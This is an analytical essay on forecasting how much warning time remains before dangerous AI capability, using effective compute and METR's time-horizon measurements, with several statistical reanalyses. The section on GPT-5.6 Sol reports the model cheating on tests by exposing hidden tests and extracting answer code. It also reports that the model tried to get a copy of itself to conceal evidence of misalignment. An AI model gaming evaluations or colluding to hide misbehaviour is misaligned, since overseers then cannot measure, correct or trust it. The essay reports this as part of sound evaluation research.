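Davidson's average is lower than the recent growth of training compute alone because he expected spending on chips to run into limits. The lower rows assume that it won't before AI has crossed the gap. The faster algorithms improve, the less training runs have to grow. Without any algorithmic progress, crossing four orders of magnitude takes a training run 10,000 times larger than the one at the start. With threefold progress a year, the run has to be only about 200 times larger, and with tenfold progress about 40 times. The faster estimates therefore require less from chip factories and power stations, but they depend more heavily on a rate of software progress that researchers have struggled to measure.

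The gap and the growth rate must also cover the same kinds of improvement. At Anthropic's rate of 35-fold a year, effective compute would grow by four orders of magnitude in 31 months, or in 45 months without the informal factor for progress after pre-training. The longer figure applies if the gap refers to models without such improvements, and the shorter one if the gap allows for them. A forecaster who takes the gap from one source and the rate from another can easily be wrong by a year without noticing.

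### GPT-4 to GPT-5 in effective compute

OpenAI has not published either term of E = A × C for GPT-4 or GPT-5, so we have to estimate the increase in effective compute between them from assumed growth rates. If training compute followed its trend of 4.5-fold growth a year, it rose about 38-fold in the 29 months between the two models. Software progress of threefold a year would multiply that increase by 14, and tenfold a year would multiply it by 260.

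| Yearly software factor | Increase in effective compute | Number of fourfold steps | Time to cross a gap of 4 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38-fold | 2.6 | 73 months |
| 3 | 540-fold | 4.5 | 42 months |
| 10 | 9,900-fold | 6.6 | 29 months |

The range is even wider if GPT-5's training compute was below the trend. With only three times the compute of GPT-4 and software progress of 9% a year, effective compute would have risen less than fourfold, and Anthropic's old fourfold threshold would not have required a new test between the two models. Such a small increase is hard to believe, because reasoning training alone greatly raised mathematics scores in that period. Since effective compute should reflect performance, this suggests that at least one of the two assumptions is wrong.

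The highest figure also makes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as large as Davidson's central estimate of the entire gap between automating 20% of cognitive work and automating all of it. GPT-5 did not automate all cognitive work, but the two numbers could both still be right, because GPT-4 may have been well below the 20% level. To estimate the time left from this step, a forecaster would also have to know where GPT-4 was on the scale.

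## Time horizon: METR's measurements from 2025 to 2026

A forecaster who uses effective compute has to guess both where GPT-4 was on that scale and how far GPT-5 moved beyond it. Time horizons measure both models in hours of human work, a unit most people can picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure. METR had noticed that AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. It found that the time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would complete it.

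Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters describe the rate of progress by its doubling time, and the formula for lead time becomes

lead time = doubling time × log₂(horizon at danger point / horizon at warning point).

Suppose the warning point is a horizon of one hour and the danger point is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. These points are 7.4 doublings apart. METR's March 2025 estimate of the doubling time, seven months, gives a lead time of 52 months. The November 2026 estimate, 3.6 months, gives 27 months.

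### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is correct. METR pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

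To test a model, METR connects it to a program that gives it tools and manages its work step by step. Staff adjust this setup on a small practice set and then run the model six times on each task in the main set. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability p of success on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂(t / h))).

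Here h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%:

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.39 / b).

METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025). These two numbers imply that b is about 0.56 and determine the rest of the curve.

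| Length of task for a human expert | GPT-5's success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 12.5 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the curve has only two parameters. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR explained that doing better on very long tasks could lower a model's 80% horizon by making the whole curve flatter. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, for which it is hard to get reliable human times.

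The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate affects when models reach a given time horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2.5 doublings longer than its 80% horizon. If a catastrophe required an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of a certain length, it would come about 17 months after the 50% horizon reached that length, assuming a doubling time of seven months, or 9 months after, assuming 3.6 months. If a forecaster uses 80% horizons for both the warning point and the danger point, this delay cancels out, provided the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape.

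METR also needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's horizon, and it skips some models. When it updated its list in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. A model may therefore pass a warning point before METR has measured it.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time the AI spends on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model's even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

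The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code would often be much faster, so a two-hour task on METR's scale may take that employee much less than two hours. A long job made of separate pieces also doesn't count as a long task, so a model that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems has still only done one-hour tasks.

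METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can check. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A danger point such as "a horizon of one month" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of work and how the result will be judged.

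### The doubling time in versions 1.0 and 1.1

METR's first dataset, now called Time Horizon 1.0, showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. The total rose from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched testing software, but this explained only a small part of the changes in the results.

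| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days (with version 1.0 results for the oldest models) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (95% interval 129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds the doubling time of 196 days to seven months, but it is closer to six and a half. The doubling time of 131 days is about 4.3 months. The estimate depends more on the starting year than on the version. In version 1.0, leaving out models from before 2024 cuts the doubling time almost in half.

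Version 1.1 makes progress since 2023 look faster because it lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Costa compared seven models that had results in both versions and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling in version 1.0 corresponded to about 1.2 doublings in version 1.1. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's new figure.

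The sample has only seven models, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to reliably detect a 10% departure from a slope of 1. There is also little independent evidence to compare with METR's. METR's programme produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's audit, and repeated results from one programme can share the same errors.

Both versions measure tasks in hours of human work, so someone who has set a danger point at a month-long task has no obvious reason to change it when the version changes. The 7.4 doublings from one hour to one month take 40 months at version 1.0's post-2023 rate and 32 months at version 1.1's, a difference that comes mainly from METR's choice of tasks. If people converted their thresholds along with the doubling time, a slope other than 1 would not change the estimate, because the extra doublings and the faster rate would cancel.

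It is also uncertain whether the doubling time will stay constant. In 2025, METR compared an exponential trend with a linear and a hyperbolic one, and the exponential fitted much better. It did not use a curve that levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown. However, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four reasonable models that fit the version 1.1 data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Fit alone therefore doesn't justify choosing a constant doubling time over the other models when forecasting several years ahead.

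### GPT-4 to GPT-5 in doublings

The commonly used time horizons are about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a 34-fold increase, or 5.1 doublings. These figures mix the two versions, because 4 minutes is close to GPT-4's result in version 1.1 and 2 hours 17 minutes is GPT-5's result in the original version. The table also shows the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 within each version.

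| Source of the horizons | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Doublings | Next equal step, doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 5.4 min | 138 min | 4.7 | 33 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| Common figures | 4 min | 137 min | 5.1 | 36 months | 22 months | 18 months |
| Version 1.1 | 3.5 min | 214 min | 5.9 | 42 months | 26 months | 21 months |

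The actual step took 29 months, or one doubling every 5.7 months on the common figures. The seven-month trend gives a longer time for the next step because it includes the slower years before GPT-4, while the most recent trend gives a shorter time because progress sped up during the step. By the common figures, a model one more step ahead would have a horizon of about 78 hours, or two working weeks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, casts doubt on whether the step from two hours to two working weeks is as large as the step from four minutes to two hours.

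### Too few long tasks

Estimating a model's 50% time horizon requires some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the others.

The longer tasks had made the estimates more precise at first. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate in version 1.0 to 2.3 times in version 1.1. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 4.3 months.

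In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast because progress might have sped up. A model released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 then had a measured horizon of 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but by early March she thought her forecast was much too low.

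With so few informative tasks, small decisions in the analysis also matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. METR reported that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress at recent rates.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A month later, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model completed some tasks that no public model in METR's tests had managed, and METR could not set the limit. METR judged the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported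 this. It also thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and prioritised information poorly.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or more than 270

In June 2026 METR ran its version 1.1 tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

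METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. The upper end of the interval for that estimate was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The last two columns of the table use an invented danger point of 2,000 hours, about one year of full-time work, to show how much the scoring changes the estimated time left.

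| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Time to 2,000 hours, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 52 months | 27 months |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 34 months | 17 months |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given | under 21 months | under 11 months |

The highest and lowest results are at least 4.6 doublings apart, nearly as far apart as GPT-4 and GPT-5 in version 1.0. Each way of scoring a cheating attempt makes a different assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes that it couldn't, although the model may just have taken an easier route. Counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving it out works only if the remaining tasks are a fair sample, which is doubtful when so many of the missing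 ones are long. The wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect the result, since METR thinks it influences how often a model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. That is a sensible way to judge one model when the main test has failed, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it can't also be evidence that progress was still on trend. A sudden acceleration would shorten the lead time most, and it is also what METR would be most likely to miss by reasoning this way.

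The cheating was a possible warning sign. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Such behaviour would have prevented a regulator from measuring the time horizon at which it became detectable.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's published account because it drew on confidential information. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but advised the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

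### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published new results for public models, focusing on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the rest of its title. It has a section on robustness checks, and its appendices cover how METR estimated task difficulty, diagnostics for the time horizons, and the modelling behind an index called MCI.

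METR had added tasks that it expected to take people far longer than its original ones, and tasks that were more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with the new tasks, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour horizon would match the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026.

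The figures are roughly consistent with the earlier measurements. An increase from GPT-5's original horizon to 40 hours is 4.1 doublings, and the update came 15 months after GPT-5. That gives a doubling time of at most 3.7 months, or 4.4 months with GPT-5's version 1.1 result. This is only a rough check because the tasks are different.

Some press reports make the acceleration look smaller than it was. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but METR's first published figure was seven. Four months is closer to the version 1.1 trend for models since 2023. The trend may keep changing if AI speeds up its own development, and a METR study of Anthropic earlier that month suggested this might already be happening.

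Longer tasks let METR test stronger models, but they make the human baseline less reliable. Few organisations would pay several experts to spend weeks on the same test task, and most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

### Errors in the human times

Nine days after the update, ErnestScribbler (2026) published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of how much these human times matter. METR's standard calculation leaves out failed human attempts and treats each task's length as exact, even when it is based on only a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler carried the resulting uncertainty in task lengths through to the horizons and the trend.

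The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful experts' times indicate. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, lead times don't change, because every horizon shifts by the same number of doublings and the distance between two points on the scale stays the same. A 10% error in the doubling time changes a lead time of 27 months by less than three months.

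The error does not cancel if a forecaster reads today's horizon from METR's chart but takes the danger point from another source, such as an estimate of how long a real team would need for a dangerous project. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so the expected date could move earlier or later by a little over four months at the current doubling rate, or by about eight months at the old rate.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts. If it did, the longest tasks would have taken the people who did the easier ones more time than METR recorded, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's chart shows. Estimated times could cause a similar problem if they become less accurate as tasks get longer. An error that grows with task length changes the doubling time, so it can change the lead time even when both points come from METR's scale.

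### Work that needs judgment

Reinforcement learning has been most successful in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR therefore included tasks that call for judgment in the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

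Evaluation design improved somewhat. METR rated the newer Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America also quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models were weak at open-ended work.

Companies' own data show a similar gap. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. According to Faisal, the author and investor Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons on real work. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

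A gap of 33 to 41 times is a little over five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach any given length about 18 or 19 months after horizons on METR's tasks did. This delay could lengthen the lead time if the warning comes from a coding test and the danger depends on messier work. If both depend on messier work, the delay cancels out, and only the growth rate on that work matters.

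METR's earlier comparisons across fields found similar growth rates, but they used benchmarks with clear scores. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to verify. Evaluation design so far has only two ratings, "clearly below the bar" and, about a year later, "borderline above the bar". These show that models improved, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

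## Whether equal multiples of task length are equal steps: a 2026 reanalysis

The lead-time formula for time horizons treats the step from one-hour to two-hour tasks as equal to the step from 10-hour to 20-hour tasks. In October 2026 the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their fit doesn't use release dates.

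### The straight line and the curve

METR normally fits a separate S-shaped curve to each system, so each has its own steepness. A few failures on trivial tasks can then distort the whole curve. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The edit could only make the model look better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. Barry also found that predictions for unseen tasks improved as he pulled the systems' slopes closer together, and were best when every system had the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian use this shared-slope version as their baseline:

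log(p / (1 − p)) = a_j − b × log₂ t.

Here p is the probability that system j completes a task that takes a human expert a time t, p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and a_j is the system's ability. Each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds by the slope b, which is the same for all systems. If b were 0.56, as on GPT-5's original curve, every doubling would divide the odds by about 1.75, whether the task grew from one minute to two or from 10 hours to 20. At the 50% horizon h the odds are even, so log₂ h = a_j / b, and every doubling of the horizon requires the same gain in ability. The baseline therefore assumes that equal multiples of task length are equal steps, so it can't be used to test whether they are.

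The revised equation replaces the straight line with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_j − b × f(log₂ t).

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and its slope can vary but the curve never decreases. The 50% horizon is now the task length h at which f(log₂ h) = a_j / b. The same gain in ability therefore adds much more to the horizon where f is nearly flat than where it is steep. METR had tried flexible curves before without beating the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because each system had its own curve, whereas all 26 systems share one in their model.

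The reanalysis also includes a fuller version in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and related tasks tend to be hard or easy together. This version accounts for the tendency of one system's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, the baseline would predict that all attempts succeed or all fail for about 60% of system-task pairs. The actual figure was 83%, so a sixth or seventh attempt adds much less information than the first.

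### Predicting unseen tasks

A more flexible curve nearly always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as a simpler curve does, so the two have to be compared on new data. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the models on four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. Keeping each family in a single group prevented the models from being tested on near-copies of the tasks used to fit them.

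The reanalysis used four scores. The log score penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the Brier score averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. The other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. Combining the four scores with three ways of weighting the task families gave 12 comparisons. The shared-slope baseline beat METR's usual method on 11 of them, and both revised versions beat the baseline on all 12.

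The twelve wins are weaker evidence than twelve independent wins would be, because every comparison uses the same underlying results. The reanalysis mainly changes the middle of METR's chart. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. For most individual systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

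### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted f is nearly flat for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. So on average, a 25-minute task was barely harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings.

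Nguyen and Fithian call this a problem of *comparability*, because equal differences on the scale don't mean the same thing everywhere. It comes from a local failure of *predictiveness*. Human time predicts AI success well across METR's whole task set but poorly within the flat stretch, so if a system's horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes, one can infer little about which tasks it can newly do. The problem may be worse for other kinds of work. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of paid work.

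The reanalysis assumes that METR's human times are accurate, but they aren't. In a note for METR, Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The flat stretch spans only a factor of 15, so errors of that size could mix 5-minute tasks with 20-minute ones and hide a real difference in difficulty. The errors probably don't fully explain the flat stretch, because Barry saw no clear sign that they were larger for some task lengths than for others, and the rest of the curve isn't flat.

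If equal multiples are not equal steps, the lead-time formula needs f:

lead time = time per unit of difficulty × (f(log₂ danger point) − f(log₂ warning point)).

Suppose that f rises by one unit per doubling on its straight parts and by only a fifth of a unit (an invented figure) per doubling in the flat stretch, and that AI gains one unit every 4.3 months, the doubling time since 2023 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). Counting doublings, the increase from 3 to 30 minutes and the increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours each take 14 months. With f, the first takes three months and the second still takes 14.

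### GPT-4 to GPT-5 again

The time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. That is 5.1 doublings, of which 2.9 lie below 30 minutes. If each doubling below 30 minutes counted as a fifth of an ordinary one, using the same invented value as before, the whole increase would be worth only 2.8 ordinary doublings. Another increase of that size would take the horizon to about 16 hours, compared with 78 hours if all doublings counted equally.

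That correction probably goes too far, because METR's published horizons behave like ability scores. Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities a_j from their fuller model and set the unit and zero to match METR's scale. The published horizons matched these abilities almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they matched the model's own horizons. This is probably because METR's method places each system by its results on all the tasks, not just those near its horizon, so a local flat stretch hardly moves the system's position. The error comes from converting that position into minutes.

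The 5.1 doublings are therefore still a reasonable measure of how much ability rose between the two models, at least on METR's tasks. GPT-4's 4-minute horizon is more doubtful, because the revised horizons for several systems in that part of the range fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

Whether a forecaster needs f, the conversion from time to difficulty, therefore depends on how the danger point was set. If the starting point and the danger point are both positions of systems on METR's chart, the forecaster can count doublings and ignore the flat stretch. If the danger point is an actual task length, such as "AI that completes half of all month-long projects", the forecaster needs f, and f has to hold at that length.

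### Tasks longer than 30 hours

Nobody knows the shape of f at one month, because none of the 228 tasks is longer than 30 hours. The analysis does not include the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the nearly straight line may not continue for longer tasks, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal any new flat or steep stretches. The curve could be flat where week-long jobs are mostly routine work, or steep where they take a week because a person needs days to understand the problem.

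The table again uses a warning point of one hour and a danger point of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. Of the 7.4 doublings between them, 4.9 lie within the range of METR's tasks. The other 2.5 lie beyond it, and the slopes used for them are invented.

| Slope of f beyond 30 hours | Distance in units of difficulty | Lead time at 4.3 months per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per doubling (nearly flat) | 5.4 | 23 months |
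| 1 per doubling (straight) | 7.4 | 32 months |
| 2 per doubling (steep) | 9.9 | 42 months |

### Human time may itself be exponential

Gregory Lewis, one of the earlier critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, raised a more basic doubt in August 2026. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty:

human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − the person's ability).

Each extra unit of difficulty then multiplies the time by a constant. Lewis expects that a doctoral exam question in mathematics would take him weeks of studying textbooks. A doctoral student would answer it much faster, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics.

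He has some evidence for the formula. Psychologists find that the times people take to complete tasks, from simple reactions to untimed tests, roughly follow a lognormal distribution, and they commonly model ability as multiplying or dividing the time. METR's data look similar. Different people's times for the same task scatter on a logarithmic scale, and METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at tasks taken from METR's code. A task's length would then depend on the kind of person doing it.

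If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with ability, so linear growth in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons. He also found that the logarithm of the horizon closely follows the simple percentage of METR's tasks that a system completes, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about six percentage points. This fits well with Nguyen and Fithian's finding about ability scores.

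Lewis's best-known example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with 719 minutes. If minutes were equal units of ability, this gain of 426 minutes would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, even though the two versions came out two and a half months apart by Cotra's count. Measured in doublings, the gain is 1.3, about a quarter of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

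The 719-minute estimate for Opus 4.6 is unreliable. When Barry left out the public tasks, the model's horizon fell to 431 minutes, mostly because it had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, so on private tasks alone the gain over Opus 4.5 might be about half a doubling. Lewis concedes that the example favours him, and that on 80% horizons the gain was only 40% of all earlier growth. But he can make the same point with Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and it holds for anything that doubles, since the latest doubling always adds as much as all the earlier growth.

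Lewis also doubts that AI progress sped up in 2024. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are very short single actions, and most of the rest come from a separate collection of longer tasks. Progress appeared to accelerate around when systems had mastered the short ones. Longer tasks may separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply because they require many correct actions in a row. A system that gets each action right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row, while one that gets each right 99.5% of the time has a 61% chance. Steady improvement would then look like slow growth followed by faster growth.

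Nguyen and Fithian's equations can't settle this because they give all tasks the same slope b. Barry listed task-specific slopes among the changes he had not tried. If Lewis is right, the shorter doubling time may still be correct for long tasks, but its fall from seven months to about four is no reason to expect it to keep falling.

### Hours as paid labour

One argument for taking hours literally is that employers pay for them. A January 2026 note from METR describes the time horizon as an amount of serial human labour, or work one person does step by step. A system that can take on jobs twice as long might be twice as useful, regardless of its intelligence.

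Lewis accepts that this helps a little, but argues that horizons are only loosely connected to usefulness. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to, with many caveats, a 20% gain. Usefulness can also jump without a jump in horizons, as Lewis thinks it did when coding agents transformed programming while horizons stayed on trend. For economic questions, he would rather look at economic data.

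*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the 80% horizon on real internal work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If the gap keeps widening, going from one horizon to a longer one on real work will take more time than METR's chart implies. However, the data cover only four months at one company, and the extrapolations also have errors.

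### The same doublings on each reading

If horizons keep doubling every 4.3 months, the 7.4 doublings from one hour to 167 hours will take 32 months. This is true whether ability is proportional to the logarithm of the horizon (the logarithmic reading) or to the horizon itself (the labour reading), but the two readings spread the progress differently over those months. After 16 months, the horizon is about 13 hours. AI has then covered half the distance on the logarithmic reading but only 7% on the labour reading, which puts half the distance in the last 4.3 months. A safety researcher who accepts the labour reading should therefore expect to have systems that resemble the dangerous ones for only the last few months of a lead time of nearly three years.

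The two readings also disagree about what steady progress would look like. The table starts from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours.

| What grows steadily | Rate | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the horizon | One doubling every 4.3 months | 16 months |
| Horizon in hours | 2.8 hours a month, as from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 55 months |

Judging by the record so far, the first row is clearly the better forecast, since a straight line in hours has fitted METR's data badly. Task length has grown more regularly in doublings than in hours, but that doesn't prove that ability is logarithmic in time.

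The distance to some danger points may not be measurable in doublings of task length. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. If the typical expert would never finish a task, the task has no human completion time, and a forecaster can't place it on METR's scale.

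## Forecasts that convert one scale into another

AI companies plan their computing budgets years ahead, but nobody can measure a model's time horizon until the model exists. If forecasters could reliably convert compute into time horizon, they could use those budgets to estimate when AI will reach a danger threshold defined in hours of work. Too few systems have public figures for both compute and horizon to establish a conversion from data alone. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived a conversion mainly from theory and used it to estimate how much a slowdown in computing would delay longer horizons.

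### From compute to hours

The theory has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C),

where C is training compute and A is the multiplier for better algorithms. The second describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is the compute a company uses for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists use the same form for research in general, usually with researchers as the input.

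Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles where A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so A grows λ/β times as fast as E. The first equation gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and

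growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

Horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. F must therefore be a power law, Y = k × (A × C)^γ. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of horizons, lengthening a seven-month doubling time to fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, which means that doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. At that rate, Anthropic's old fourfold step in effective compute equals about 0.9 doublings of the horizon. Davidson's central gap of four orders of magnitude equals about six doublings, enough to lengthen a one-hour horizon to about 65 hours.

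On the common figures, the horizon doubled 5.1 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which converts to a 2,400-fold increase in effective compute. If training compute rose 38-fold, in line with its trend, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 63, or about 5.6-fold a year. That is faster than most estimates of software progress. The result also depends on METR's choice of tasks, since the horizons from version 1.0 convert to a 1,300-fold increase and those from version 1.1 to 8,200-fold.

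### The Llama and Qwen test

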